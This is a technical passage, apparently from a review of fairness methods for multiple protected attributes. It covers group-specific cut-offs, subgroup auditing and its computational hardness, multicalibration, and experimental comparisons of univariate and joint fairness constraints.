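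### Hiding protected attributes from the model

The method must also alter new people's records before the model can score them. A new defendant has no recorded outcome yet, so the method averages over the possible outcomes and alters only the features. This requires the defendant's race and gender.

If the model also receives race and gender, and its outputs follow the probabilities in the altered data, its outputs for new people will have the same outcome rate in each group as the altered data. An ordinary classifier with a 50% cut-off may not preserve these rates. Suppose two groups both have a reoffending rate of 40% in the altered data. In the first, everyone has a 40% risk. In the second, half have an 80% risk and half have none. The classifier flags nobody in the first group and half of the second. A designer should therefore measure each group's rate in the model's decisions as well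 as in the altered data.

A model that is not allowed to use race or gender must apply the same relationship between features and outcomes to everyone. The guarantee then holds only if race and gender add no information about the altered outcome beyond what the altered features contain. Adding this condition makes the problem non-convex, because the altered features and their relationship to the outcome are both variables, and the constraint multiplies them.

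Calmon and colleagues offer two ways around this. The designer can keep the original relationship between features and outcomes and alter only the features. This lets an organisation keep a classifier it has already trained, but the problem may have no solution. Alternatively, the solver can alternate between the two unknowns, optimising one while holding the other fixed. Each step is a convex problem, but the result may be only locally optimal.

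In both versions, the classifier does not use race or gender, but the step that alters the features does. This could matter legally. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* notes that EU law forbids insurers from using gender to calculate prices. An insurer that altered each customer's features according to gender, then passed them to a pricing model that does not use gender, would have a weak claim to be following this rule.

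### Training with one multiplier per group

In-processing can avoid altering records by giving each constraint a multiplier that sets the penalty for breaking it. GroupFair, the algorithm of Yang, Cisse and Koyejo, repeatedly finds the classifier with the lowest total of prediction errors and penalties, then raises the multiplier of each constraint that this classifier broke and lowers the multiplier of each one it met with room to spare. The final system averages the classifiers from all rounds, which in practice means choosing one of them at random for each decision.

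For statistical parity, the prices amount to different cut-offs for different people. Let $\lambda_g$ be group $g$'s net price, which is positive if the group's selection rate is too high and negative if it is too low. Let $\pi_g$ be the group's share of the population. The classifier that minimises errors plus priced violations accepts a person with attributes $a$ when the chance that their true label is positive exceeds

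$$t(a) = \frac12 + \frac12\Big(\sum_{g \ni a} \frac{\lambda_g}{\pi_g} - \sum_g \lambda_g\Big).$$

The first sum covers every constrained group that the person belongs to. Under separate constraints on gender and race, a Black woman's cut-off includes one term for women and another for Black people. Suppose the gender prices move the cut-off by four percentage points in either direction and the race prices by six:

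| Cut-off | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 60% | 52% |
| Black applicants | 48% | 40% |

All four combinations have different cut-offs, although no constraint applies to a combination. Theorem 3.1 of Yang, Cisse and Koyejo proves more generally that the optimal classifier's rule depends on the combination even when each constraint covers only one attribute. The proof uses the averaging argument to rewrite the problem in terms of the combinations. Within each combination, the optimal rule is a random mixture of at most two classifiers of this type.

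An organisation that chooses separate constraints must therefore still handle combinations, because its system needs to know both an applicant's race and gender to meet those constraints with the fewest errors. The two forms differ in how freely the cut-offs can vary. Under separate constraints, the difference between men's and women's cut-offs has to be the same for both races, eight points in the table. Joint constraints remove that restriction by letting each combination's cut-off be adjusted separately. With two genders and seven racial categories, separate constraints leave seven differences between cut-offs to adjust, compared with 13 under joint constraints.

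Using different cut-offs for different groups is also the legally riskiest way to meet a constraint. Title VII bans race- or sex-specific cut-offs for employment tests, so a US employer could not use this table for a hiring test, whether the constraints were joint or univariate.

GroupFair has two versions. The retraining version retrains a weighted classifier in every round, while the plug-in version estimates each person's chance of a positive label once and then adjusts only the cut-offs. On four datasets with univariate constraints, the plug-in version took between 4 and 12 seconds on average, and the retraining version took between 69 and 684 seconds. The plug-in version seemed to exceed its limits more often on new data, probably because errors in the estimated chances carry over into the cut-offs. Both versions approach the best possible classifier as data accumulate, but this guarantee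 is limited by the amount of data on the smallest constrained group.

Listing the groups was also faster than searching for them. On three datasets with constraints on combinations of any subset of the attributes, the plug-in version took between 13 and 700 seconds. The algorithm of Kearns and colleagues, which searches for a violated group in each round, took between 822 and 2,214 seconds to reach similar accuracy and fairness.

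With two outcomes and groups that do not overlap, the retraining version can reproduce an earlier algorithm, exponentiated gradient. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends that algorithm to decisions with more than two outcomes and to several fairness criteria at once. The paper formulates it for one protected attribute, so a designer who wants joint control first has to merge race and gender into a single attribute. For 14 combinations and five possible outcomes, statistical parity then takes 70 equations and equalized odds 350.

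### How recent methods compare

| Method | What it limits | What it guarantees | What makes it expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised exponentiated gradient (Boubekraoui and colleagues) | Several linear criteria at once, for one attribute or a merged one | A random mixture of classifiers within a preset distance of the optimum on the training data | Retraining in every round, with more multipliers for each added group or outcome |
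| Bayes-optimal rules (Yang, Huang and Chang) | Each combination's difference from the overall rate, or its ratio to that rate | The lowest possible error under the limit, if the estimated probabilities are exact | Finding one multiplier per combination |
| Distance-covariance penalty (*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*) | Any dependence between predictions and the attributes taken together | No fixed limit; the designer adjusts the penalty and checks the result | Comparing every pair of people in the data |
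| Mixed-integer optimisation (Němeček and colleagues) | Size-weighted gaps for combinations over any subset of the attributes | Every group within the limit on the training data, if the search for violations finishes | Solver time, which can reach hours |

A Bayes-optimal rule is the best rule available to someone who knows the true probabilities. When the system is allowed to use protected attributes, Yang, Huang and Chang derive a constant cut-off for each combination, as in the formula above. Their main addition is the rule for systems that are not allowed to use them. For statistical parity, an applicant's cut-off under this rule is an average of the combinations' cut-offs, weighted by the probability that a person with the applicant's features belongs to each combination.

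Suppose the combinations have the cut-offs in the table above, and an application's features give a 70% chance that the applicant is a Black woman and a 10% chance for each other combination. The application's cut-off is then 0.7 × 40% + 0.1 × (60% + 52% + 48%) = 44%. A white man with identical features gets the same cut-off. The system estimates race and gender from the features instead of reading them directly, and errors in those estimates can leave the groups' selection rates outside the limit.

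Like a reference constraint, the ratio version compares each combination with one overall rate, so a limit of 0.8 does not enforce the four-fifths rule between combinations. The experiments had four combinations, and the researchers chose the multipliers by trying a grid of values. With 21 values for each multiplier, four combinations give 194,481 settings, and 14 combinations give more than a billion billion. The researchers suggest solving for the multipliers instead, which is the only realistic option for a longer list of combinations.

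All of these rules require a designer to divide age into bands, but the penalty in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* does not. It uses distance covariance, which measures whether people who differ more in their protected attributes also tend to differ more in their predictions. In the whole population, distance covariance is zero exactly when predictions and attributes are independent. It also detects differences that do not show up in averages, such as when two groups have the same average insurance premium but premiums vary more in one group.

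The paper considers three ways to handle several attributes. The univariate approach adds up a separate penalty for each attribute. The second approach, joint distance covariance, also penalizes how strongly the attributes depend on each other. Training cannot change that dependence, so when age and ethnicity are related, the penalty may never reach zero, and giving it a large weight can make training unstable. The paper proposes a third approach, which joins the attributes into one vector and measures only how predictions depend on that vector. The designer should first put the attributes on comparable scales, since otherwise an age gap of 30 years would count far more than a difference in gender.

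This penalty needs protected attributes during training but not when the model makes a decision, which suits insurers who may not use gender in their prices. The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of people. A dataset of 10,000 people has about 50 million pairs, and one of 100,000 has about five billion. Because the penalty averages over all pairs, and a group that makes up 1% of the population appears in only 2% of them, the model can have a low penalty while treating that group very differently. The designer therefore still has to check each combination's rate.

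Mixed-integer optimisation gives a stronger guarantee. It solves problems in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, such as a 0-or-1 decision. Němeček and colleagues use it to train simple models, such as linear classifiers, and obtain one fixed classifier instead of a random mixture. The solver adds a constraint for a group only when a proposed classifier violates that group's limit, so training on a census dataset with 12 protected attributes and 56 million possible groups required only about ten constraints on average.

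The classifiers were trained on 10,000 records per dataset, with a time limit of four hours. The fairness limit, usually 0.01, applied to gaps in false positive rates weighted by group size, so it did not protect very small groups. The classifiers met this limit almost exactly on the training data and lost little accuracy. On new data, violations were mostly less than 1.5 times the limit.

With a short list of combinations, a designer can avoid this weakness within the same framework. Němeček and colleagues exclude ratio measures because their method needs linear constraints. But once the groups are fixed, requiring one group's selection rate to be at least 80% of another's is a linear constraint on the individual decisions. The designer can therefore write the four-fifths rule into the problem for all 14 combinations of sex and race, with no allowance for small groups.

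## Finding harmed subgroups when they cannot all be listed

Writing a constraint for every combination is impractical when there are many protected attributes or when they are continuous. The dataset on 1,994 US communities has 18 protected attributes, all continuous, such as the percentage of residents or of police officers who belong to each racial group. A designer can still specify what kinds of group to protect by choosing a subgroup class, which is a family of yes-or-no rules over the protected attributes.

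Subgroups are usually defined by conjunctions or linear threshold rules. A conjunction requires particular values on some attributes and ignores the rest, as in "Black, female and over 40". A linear threshold rule, or halfspace, gives each attribute a weight and includes everyone whose weighted total reaches a cut-off. If being Black, female and over 40 each have a weight of 1, a cut-off of 3 picks out the same group as the conjunction, while a cut-off of 2 picks out everyone with at least two of the three characteristics. Linear threshold rules can express every conjunction of two-valued attributes and many other groups, and they can use continuous attributes directly. Among the 1,994 communities, they can pick out up to about $10^{44}$ different groups.

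### An audit as a prediction problem

To check statistical parity over such a class, an auditor needs each person's protected attributes and the decision about them. The auditor doesn't need to see the system's other inputs or even know what they are, which helps when a company treats them as trade secrets. Kearns and colleagues reduce the audit to asking whether any rule in the class can predict the decisions from the protected attributes alone.

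After shifting 50 approvals in each combination of gender and race, the invented lender approves 500 of its 1,000 applicants and exactly 50% of each gender and each race. The table treats each rule as a prediction that the lender approves the group's members and refuses everyone else.

| Rule | Members | Approved members | Correct predictions, of 1,000 | Size-weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 500 | 250 | 500 | 0 |
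| Black | 400 | 200 | 500 | 0 |
| Black man | 200 | 150 | 600 | 0.05 above average |
| White woman | 300 | 200 | 600 | 0.05 above average |
| Black woman | 200 | 50 | 400 | 0.05 below average |
| White man | 300 | 100 | 400 | 0.05 below average |
| Black man or white woman | 500 | 350 | 700 | 0.10 above average |

The rule "man" predicts approvals no better than chance. "Black man" correctly classifies the 150 approved Black men and the 450 refused applicants outside the group. "Black woman" is right only 400 times, so its opposite, "not a Black woman", is right 600 times. A rule that predicts approvals unusually well identifies a favoured group, and one that predicts them unusually badly identifies a harmed group.

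Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, give the exact relationship. If group $g$ has population share $\pi_g$ and selection rate $r_g$, and the overall rate is $r$, then

$$P(\text{rule } g \text{ is right}) = r\pi_g + (1-r)(1-\pi_g) + 2\pi_g(r_g - r).$$

The first two terms are the agreement expected by chance, and the last term is twice the size-weighted gap. For Black men, the sum is 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.6.

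When the overall approval rate $r$ is 50%, chance agreement is 50% for every group, so the most accurate rule has the largest gap. At other rates, accuracy alone can mislead. If a tool approves 10% of applicants, predicting that everyone is refused is right 90% of the time but identifies no group. The auditor can avoid this by adding $r$ to a group's total for each refused member and subtracting $1-r$ for each approved member. Dividing the total by the number of people in the data gives the group's size-weighted shortfall. For Black women, the total is 150 × 0.5 − 50 × 0.5 = 50, and dividing by 1,000 gives a shortfall of 0.05.

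Finding the group with the highest total is a cost-sensitive classification problem, in which mistakes about some people count more than mistakes about others. An auditor can try to solve it with ordinary machine learning software. Reversing the signs finds the most favoured group. To audit false positive rates, the auditor runs the same searches on only the people whose true label is negative.

The last row of the table shows why the choice of class matters. The lender approves 70% of one half of the applicants and 30% of the other, but neither a conjunction nor a linear threshold rule on race and gender can separate those halves. With a limit of 0.06, the lender passes a perfect audit over either class.

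### Hard to search, easy to estimate

In agnostic learning, an algorithm looks for the rule in a class that best predicts some labels, without assuming that any rule predicts them perfectly. In weak agnostic learning, whenever some rule in the class beats a coin toss by a given margin, the algorithm only has to return a rule that beats it by some smaller margin. Kearns and colleagues prove that weak agnostic learning and auditing are equivalent for classifiers that approve half of all people, meaning that an efficient method for either one gives an efficient method for the other, with the same class and the same distribution of data.

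This makes auditing hard in theory, because weak agnostic learning was already known to be hard. Even when some conjunction matches almost all the labels, finding a linear threshold rule that does noticeably better than a coin toss is NP-hard. Under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time auditing algorithm for conjunctions or linear threshold rules can be correct on every dataset.

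Some audits are feasible despite the worst-case result. With ten two-valued attributes, a computer can check all 59,049 groups. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for long lists of attributes, which produce too many groups to check one by one. Because the equivalence holds for each distribution separately, a learning method that works well on a particular dataset can also work well for auditing it.

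Sample size is a much smaller obstacle. Kearns and colleagues' bound on estimation error, described earlier, depends on a class's VC dimension, the largest number of people its rules can divide in every possible way. For linear threshold rules, this is the number of attributes plus one. For conjunctions, Hoeffding's inequality gives concrete sample sizes. The table assumes that the auditor knows the overall approval rate and wants 95% confidence that every group's estimated size-weighted gap is within 0.02 of the truth.

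| Two-valued attributes | Groups | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59,049 | about 18,000 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | about 32,000 |
| 40 | 12 billion billion | about 60,000 |

Each new attribute triples the number of groups but adds only about 1,400 people to the sample. This is possible because groups are weighted by size, so the samples still provide almost no information about very small groups.

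### Exact search and a common shortcut

Mixed-integer optimisation can find the worst conjunction of attribute values without listing every group. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) uses a binary variable for each attribute value to indicate whether the conjunction requires it, and another for each person to indicate whether they belong to the group. Constraints ensure that a person belongs to the group exactly when they have every required value. The solver then searches for the largest discrepancy among groups above a minimum size.

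An auditor who needs only a pass or fail can make the search easier by requiring the gap to be at least $\gamma$, as Němeček and colleagues do. The solver then only has to decide whether such a group exists. The software toolkit *humancompatible.detect* (2025) implements the search for the worst conjunction and is advertised as finding a provably optimal answer at practical dataset sizes. This is consistent with the hardness theorem, because a solver may still take exponential time on a difficult dataset.

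Hsu and colleagues doubt that a solver's failure to find a group proves there is none. Solvers round numbers and use complicated shortcuts to discard parts of the search, and either can make them wrongly report that no solution exists. If a solver does find a group, anyone can check the result by counting the group's members and their approvals.

Regression is faster but much less reliable. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) use linear regression to predict the loss from putting each person in the group and from leaving them out, then choose the option with the lower predicted loss. The result is a linear threshold rule, but not necessarily the best one.

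This method fails on the lender in the table. Approval is uncorrelated with gender and with race, which are independent of each other, so a regression on the two attributes gives both a coefficient of zero. It predicts the same cost for everyone and finds no group, even though a linear threshold rule can pick out Black men, whose gap is 0.05. The auditor can fix this case by adding the product of race and gender as a third input. With 18 attributes, though, there are 153 pairs, 816 triples, and even more combinations of larger sizes.

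### Guarantees for Gaussian data

The hardness theorem concerns the worst possible data, so researchers have asked whether auditing is easier on well-behaved data. Hsu and colleagues studied attributes that follow independent bell curves (a standard Gaussian distribution). They obtained a positive result for groups defined by linear threshold rules whose boundary passes through the centre of the data, so that each group contains exactly half the population.

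Fixing the size makes chance agreement the same for every group, so the best and worst predictors of the decisions are the most favoured and most harmed groups. An existing learning algorithm can find them to within any fixed error $\epsilon$ in polynomial time, but the degree of the polynomial rises steeply as $\epsilon$ shrinks. The algorithm estimates averages of products of up to about $1/\epsilon^4$ attribute values, or about 10,000 for an error of 0.1. It proves that efficient auditing is possible in principle, but it is hardly practical.

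The same paper proves that auditing remains hard for linear threshold groups of any size, even on Gaussian data. The proof divides the space of attributes into thin stripes across a secret direction and, apart from some noise, approves people in alternate stripes. A group that ends at the edge of a stripe then has slightly too many or too few approvals. Anyone who could distinguish these decisions from coin tosses without knowing the direction could solve Learning With Errors, a problem that cryptographers widely believe to be intractable. Even deciding whether a harmed group exists, without naming it, is therefore hard.

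*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extends the hardness result to groups of exactly half the population. No polynomial-time algorithm can keep its error below a level that shrinks slightly faster than $1/\sqrt{\log d}$ as the number of attributes $d$ grows, and none can guarantee finding a group whose gap is even a small fixed fraction of the largest gap. This does not rule out the 2024 algorithm, because its error stays fixed as $d$ grows.

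Neither paper shows how hard a typical audit is. Race and gender are categories, so they do not follow bell curves. The hardness results describe how difficulty grows with the number of attributes, so they do not show whether a dataset with 18 attributes is hard to audit. Hsu and colleagues suggest studying conjunctions on well-behaved distributions in future work, because conjunctions are more natural groups to audit and might allow better guarantees.

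### The learner and auditor game

After finding a harmed group, the designer still has to train a classifier that treats it better without harming another. GroupFair, the training method described earlier, keeps a multiplier for every listed group. Kearns and colleagues replace the list with a search. They describe training as a game between a Learner, which chooses classifiers, and an Auditor, which chooses groups to penalise. Each round of the version they use in practice has three steps:

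1. The Learner trains a classifier that minimises prediction error plus the average of the penalties set in all earlier rounds.
2. The Auditor takes all the classifiers so far, gives each the same weight and searches for the group with the largest size-weighted gap under this mixture.
3. If the gap exceeds the limit $\gamma$, the Auditor sets a penalty of fixed size $C$ on that group, in the direction that would narrow the gap. Otherwise it sets none.

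As in GroupFair, the final system picks one of the classifiers at random for each decision. This averages their approval rates, which helps because a single retrained classifier can overcorrect. If half the classifiers approve too few Black women and the other half too many, the mixture can approve the right share.

Suppose the constraint is statistical parity, $C$ is 10, Black women are 20% of applicants, and the Auditor has named them in one of 40 rounds and nobody in the others. The average penalty is then 10/40 = 0.25. A Learner given each applicant's true chance of repaying would approve Black women above a 40% chance and everyone else above 52.5%, instead of using 50% for all. The cut-off rises for other applicants because approving them raises the overall rate to which the constraint compares the group. The paper's cost formula omits this increase, although the constraint implies it.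 The two cut-offs move further apart if the Auditor names Black women again, and otherwise the average penalty shrinks.

Kearns and colleagues also give a version with a polynomial-time guarantee. In it, the Learner adds random noise to the accumulated costs before each retraining, so that the Auditor's latest choice doesn't change the retrained model too much. With high probability, the final mixture's error is within $\nu$ of the lowest possible under the constraint, and no group's gap exceeds $\gamma$ by more than a constant multiple of $\nu$.

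The guarantee assumes perfect solvers for both players' problems, which no algorithm can always solve efficiently, according to the hardness results. With 1,994 records, $\nu = 0.05$ and 95% confidence, the proof also requires more than 50 million rounds, each with many retrainings.

The practical version, called fictitious play, needs only one retraining and one search per round. Its proof of convergence also assumes perfect solvers and puts no useful limit on the number of rounds. Kearns and colleagues use linear regression for both players in their experiments, so neither guarantee applies. They also set $C$ to 10. By their theorem, even a perfect solution of the game could then exceed the limit by about 0.1, although the limits they tested were at most about 0.03. The classifiers may do much better than this bound, but a designer has to check them. A check that uses the same regression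 as the Auditor can miss the same groups.

### Multicalibration

Many systems produce a probability, such as an applicant's chance of repaying, and leave the decision to someone else. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) propose a corresponding requirement for such predictions, called multicalibration, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the people it gives a 70% chance turn out to have a positive label, and likewise for every other value. Multicalibration requires this, within a tolerance, inside every group in a subgroup class.

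Calibration on separate attributes can hide errors in the same way as parity does. Suppose a lender's model gives 400 applicants a 70% chance of repaying, with 100 in each combination:

| Applicants with a 70% prediction | Men | Women | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80 of 100 repay | 60 of 100 repay | 70% |
| Black | 60 of 100 repay | 80 of 100 repay | 70% |
| Both races | 70% | 70% | 70% |

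The prediction is right on average for each gender and each race, but ten percentage points off for every combination of the two. If the lender approves only applicants with at least a 75% predicted chance of repaying, it refuses all 100 Black women, although 80 of them would repay.

The training method repeats a simple update:

1. Sort people into bands by their current prediction.
2. Within the bands, search for a group whose actual rate differs from its prediction by more than the tolerance.
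3. Shift that group's predictions by the difference, and start again.

In the example, the search might first find Black women. The update raises their prediction from 70% to 80%, which puts them above the lender's cut-off. The 300 people left in the 70% band have a repayment rate of 66.7%, and further updates move white men to 80% and Black men and white women to 60%. Each move puts people into a new band, which the algorithm has to check again.

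The loop must end because every update makes the predictions more accurate. Correcting a group by an amount $\delta$ lowers its average squared error by $\delta^2$. For the 100 Black women, the total squared error falls from 17 to 16. If every update corrects at least 1% of the population by at least five percentage points, each update lowers the population's average squared error by at least 0.01 × 0.05² = 0.000025. That average starts no higher than 1 and cannot go below zero, so there can be at most 40,000 updates.

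Step 2 is the same kind of search as an audit, so it has the same computational obstacle. Kearns and colleagues note that the polynomial-time guarantee for multicalibration also assumes an agnostic learner for the class.

Multicalibration cannot replace a parity constraint. If two groups repay at different rates, a perfectly multicalibrated model will give them different predictions, and a single cut-off will usually give them different approval rates. Multicalibration also doesn't correct biased records. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues address only bias that the analysis adds, not bias already in the training data. However, multicalibration need not reduce accuracy, whereas enforcing parity often does.

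### The "doubly regressing" method

*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* still lists groups, but it does not compute a separate training penalty for each one. For the 1,994 communities, the list described earlier (single attributes, pairs and large enough combinations) contains about 650 groups.

The method builds on adversarial training, in which a second model, the discriminator, predicts from a person's score whether they belong to a given group. If the scores have the same distribution inside and outside the group, the discriminator can do no better than it would without them. Requiring equal distributions is stricter than requiring equal selection rates, because two groups can have equal shares above one cut-off and unequal shares above another. Applied directly, adversarial training would need a separate discriminator for each of the 650 groups.

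The paper uses one discriminator for all 650 groups and records each person's memberships as a list of numbers, with 1 for each group they belong to and −1 for each group they don't. A set of adjustable weights combines the list into a single number, which the discriminator tries to predict from the person's score. The name "doubly regressing" refers to fitting the discriminator and the weights at the same time.

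Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator and the weights to maximize how well the discriminator predicts membership, and adjusting the main model to reduce a sum of its own error and the discriminator's success. Putting all the weight on one group gives the ordinary measure for that group, so the maximum over all choices of weights is at least as high as the value for the worst single group. Reducing this maximum therefore limits the disparity for every group on the list.

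The bound holds only for the true maximum. Gradient methods may stop at weights that give a lower value, and the penalty can then miss the worst group. The bound could also be much too strict if a mixture of groups scored far above any single one. In the paper's experiments, the weights concentrated almost entirely on one group, which made the bound nearly equal to the worst disparity on the list.

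The method can use incomplete records. An applicant of known sex but unknown race still counts in the groups defined by sex, whereas existing methods typically discard such records.

### What a clean audit proves

A failed audit produces a group that anyone can check. A clean audit shows only that a particular search found no violation above the limit within a particular class. The strength of that evidence depends on the search:

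| Search | What a clean result establishes for the people in the data |
|---|---|
| Counting every group in the class | No group in the class exceeds the limit |
| Mixed-integer optimisation, run to the end | The same, if the solver made no numerical or search errors |
| Regression or gradient methods | This method found no group above the limit |

None of these searches covers groups outside the class, such as the union of Black men and white women, or groups defined by an unrecorded attribute. When the limit is weighted by group size, a search can also find no violation even though a small group is treated very badly.

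To extend the result to future applicants, the auditor must allow for chance. A search over billions of groups will find some that look harmed only by chance, so the auditor should measure the worst group again on people the search did not use. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses bootstrap samples to bound the disparities of many groups simultaneously, even infinitely many. The auditor can then flag the groups whose bounds show a violation and certify those whose bounds lie within the tolerance. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. This guarantee holds approximately in large samples, and a group that is not flagged may still be harmed.

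An auditor who relies on a heuristic search can measure how often it misses violations by planting some. The auditor keeps the real applicants' attributes, changes the decisions for a chosen group until its gap exceeds the limit, and then runs the search to see whether it finds a violation. Repeating this for groups of different sizes and shapes gives a detection rate to publish with the audit. The planted violations should include cancelling patterns like the lender's, because a regression on separate attributes would always miss them.

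## What separate and joint constraints achieve in experiments

Constraining each attribute separately can hide disparities between groups defined by several attributes in constructed examples, but this matters little if such patterns are rare in real data. In an early test, Kearns and colleagues trained a classifier on data about 1,994 US communities to predict which were among the 30% with the most violent crime. They limited the gaps in false positive rates on each of 18 attributes separately, splitting each continuous attribute at its mean to form 36 groups. After 13 rounds of training, all the gaps were below 0.03.

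They then audited the classifier over linear threshold rules, using the same kind of search as in their training game. The search found a subgroup containing 67.4% of the communities, whose false positive rate was 0.26 (61%) higher than the overall rate. Roughly, these were communities whose police forces had relatively many Black or Hispanic officers, or relatively few Asian officers.

This is weak evidence about decisions on people. Each record describes a community, the audit used the training data, and the subgroup is defined by a weighted rule over 18 attributes rather than a simple combination such as Black women. Univariate training also split each attribute only at its mean. A different cut-off on a single attribute might also have exposed a large gap, so the test does not separate the effect of combining attributes from the effect of coarse categories.

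The published figures are also inconsistent. If 0.26 is a 61% increase over the overall false positive rate, that rate is about 0.43. About 70% of the communities are not high-crime, so false positives alone would make the classifier wrong about 30% of the time, which is no better than predicting low crime everywhere. Yet the paper describes the error as not far above the unconstrained optimum of about 12%. The size of the gap is therefore doubtful, and the follow-up study is better evidence.

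### The follow-up on four datasets

Kearns and colleagues next compared univariate training with training over all linear threshold groups, again for false positive rates:

| Dataset | Records | Protected attributes | Subgroup gaps after univariate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities | 1,994 | 18, based on race | Much larger than after subgroup training |
| Law School | 2,053 | Race, income, age, gender | About the same |
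| Adult | 2,021 | Age, race, gender | Much larger |
| Student | 396 | Five, including age, gender and alcohol use | Larger, and unrelated to the univariate gaps |

Tightening the univariate limit also reduced the worst subgroup gap on every dataset except Student. Univariate training was enough for Law School, but the number of protected attributes does not explain why, since Adult has fewer and still had a large remaining gap.

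These gaps are weighted by group size, so multiplying one by the number of records gives the number of extra or missing false positives. On Communities, the unconstrained classifier's largest gap was 0.026, or about 52 communities. Subgroup training reduced it to below 0.005, or ten communities, but raised the error from 12% to 16%. On Student, the best univariate result left a gap of 0.002, or less than one student, so the difference between the two methods there would hardly matter in practice.

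All these results come from the training data, and the heuristic search may have missed larger gaps.

### Comparisons since 2025

*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* tested three penalties for gaps in selection rates on new data, averaging the results over five random splits. The first penalised gaps on each attribute separately. The second penalised the largest size-weighted gap between the rate for a combination of attributes and the overall rate. The third, the paper's own method, covered single attributes, pairs and sufficiently large combinations.

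| Dataset | Records | Protected attributes | Combinations present | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Sex, race, age, marital status | 16 | All three similar |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | Sex, age | 4 | All three similar |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 3,365 | Sex, race, religion | 24 | Univariate penalty worse on combinations |
| Communities | 1,994 | 18 | 1,180 | Univariate penalty worse than the combined method on both combinations and single attributes |

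On Communities, the penalty on combinations alone also did worse than the combined method on single attributes. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* presents these comparisons as curves, without a single number for each method, and its researchers were testing their own proposal. These are reasons for some caution about the small differences, but not about the results on Adult and Dutch, where the proposed method had no clear advantage.

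On the Adult dataset, univariate training left large subgroup gaps in the 2018 study but did about as well as joint training in the 2025 study. The 2018 study used about 2,000 records and compared false positive rates across every linear threshold group, while the 2025 study used the full dataset and compared selection rates across 16 attribute combinations. A designer therefore cannot conclude that univariate constraints are enough for income data in general, or whenever there are three or four attributes, because the result can depend on which rate is compared and across which groups.

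Even the agreement on Adult is evidence mainly about combinations with many members, not the smallest ones. The smallest has 192 people, or 0.4% of the dataset, so its size-weighted gap would rarely be the largest, however the model treated its members.

*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* reports a similar experiment on COMPAS. A model constrained only on whether a defendant was white had similar average predictions for white and non-white defendants, but gaps remained between men and women and between the ethnic groups within the non-white category. A joint penalty on gender and detailed ethnicity brought the predictions for all the combinations closer together. The study did not test separate penalties on gender and on detailed ethnicity, so the comparison mainly shows what happens when a designer omits an attribute or merges its values.

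### Side effects on other attributes

Constraining one attribute can widen gaps on another. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2023) applied bias-reduction methods to one attribute at a time and measured the effect on a second attribute that the methods did not consider. Several methods reduced fairness on the second attribute. One of them, Fair-SMOTE, balances the training data for the chosen attribute, which can unbalance it for others.

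Suppose a lender's records contain 80 approved men, of whom 48 are white, and 20 approved women, of whom 16 are white. To balance the genders, the lender adds three copies of each approved woman's record, bringing the number of women's records to 80. This increases the racial imbalance, because the white share of approved records rises from 64% to 70%.

The study also found that the harm was smaller when the two attributes were more positively correlated. If two attributes always coincide, improving fairness on one necessarily improves it on the other.

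Newer methods have smaller side effects. In *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025), three existing methods and two versions of a new one had negative side effects of no more than 5% on the attribute left out, much smaller than Fair-SMOTE's. The stronger version of the new method also improved intersectional fairness in 97.8% of the scenarios tested, and 74.4% of those improvements were large.

These studies strongly support constraining every listed attribute, but they support joint control less strongly, because measuring each gap separately is enough to detect when reducing a gender gap widens a racial gap.

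### What joint constraints cost in accuracy

The table compares models under joint control with unconstrained models. The measure of disparity varies by row, so values can be compared only within a row.

| Data | Protected attributes | Accuracy or error | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities, training data | 18, based on race | Error 12% to 16% | Largest size-weighted false positive gap, 0.026 to below 0.005 |
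| Adult, new data | Sex, race, age, marital status | Accuracy 85.5% to 80.4% | Largest size-weighted true positive gap, 0.057 to 0.006 |
| COMPAS, new data | Gender, ethnicity, age | Accuracy 66.3% to 63.2% | Gap measure for average predictions, 0.250 to 0.091 |
| Motor insurance, new data | Gender, region | Poisson deviance (a measure of error) 0.545 to 0.549 | The same gap measure, 0.081 to 0.006 |

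The first row is from Kearns and colleagues, the second from *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, and the others from *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*.

A loss of five percentage points in accuracy on Adult is substantial. About 76% of the people in the dataset have the lower income, so a model that always predicts low income reaches that accuracy. The constrained model lost over half of its advantage over that rule. In the insurance data, by contrast, the penalty removed over 90% of the measured gap and raised the error by less than 1%.

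The first reductions in discrimination usually add the least error. In *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, a mild joint penalty removed 74% of the divergence between the groups' predictions on COMPAS validation data and raised the error score from 0.2152 to 0.2169. A penalty eight times as strong removed another 15% of the original divergence but added four times as much error. Kearns and colleagues found similar ranges, on most of their datasets, where discrimination fell with little added error. It therefore makes sense to try several limits before deciding that joint control adds too much error.

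The training method can matter as much as the constraint. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* tests the SAFER penalty against other methods, requiring each to halve the gaps that chance could not explain. On Taiwanese credit data, SAFER met this target with a log loss of 0.45. Exponentiated gradient met it with a log loss of 0.63, close to the 0.69 that results from predicting a probability of 50% for every case. On three other datasets, none of the tested settings of exponentiated gradient met the target.

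These figures do not measure the extra error from choosing joint over univariate control. In principle, joint control cannot give a lower error than univariate control at the same tolerance, because a joint limit on rates implies the univariate ones. On Student, however, subgroup training raised the error by two percentage points and eliminated the measured gap, while univariate training raised it by over three points and left a small gap. Imperfect optimisation can produce such reversals, so when the two forms differ by only a point or two of accuracy, the difference may come from the software rather than the constraint.

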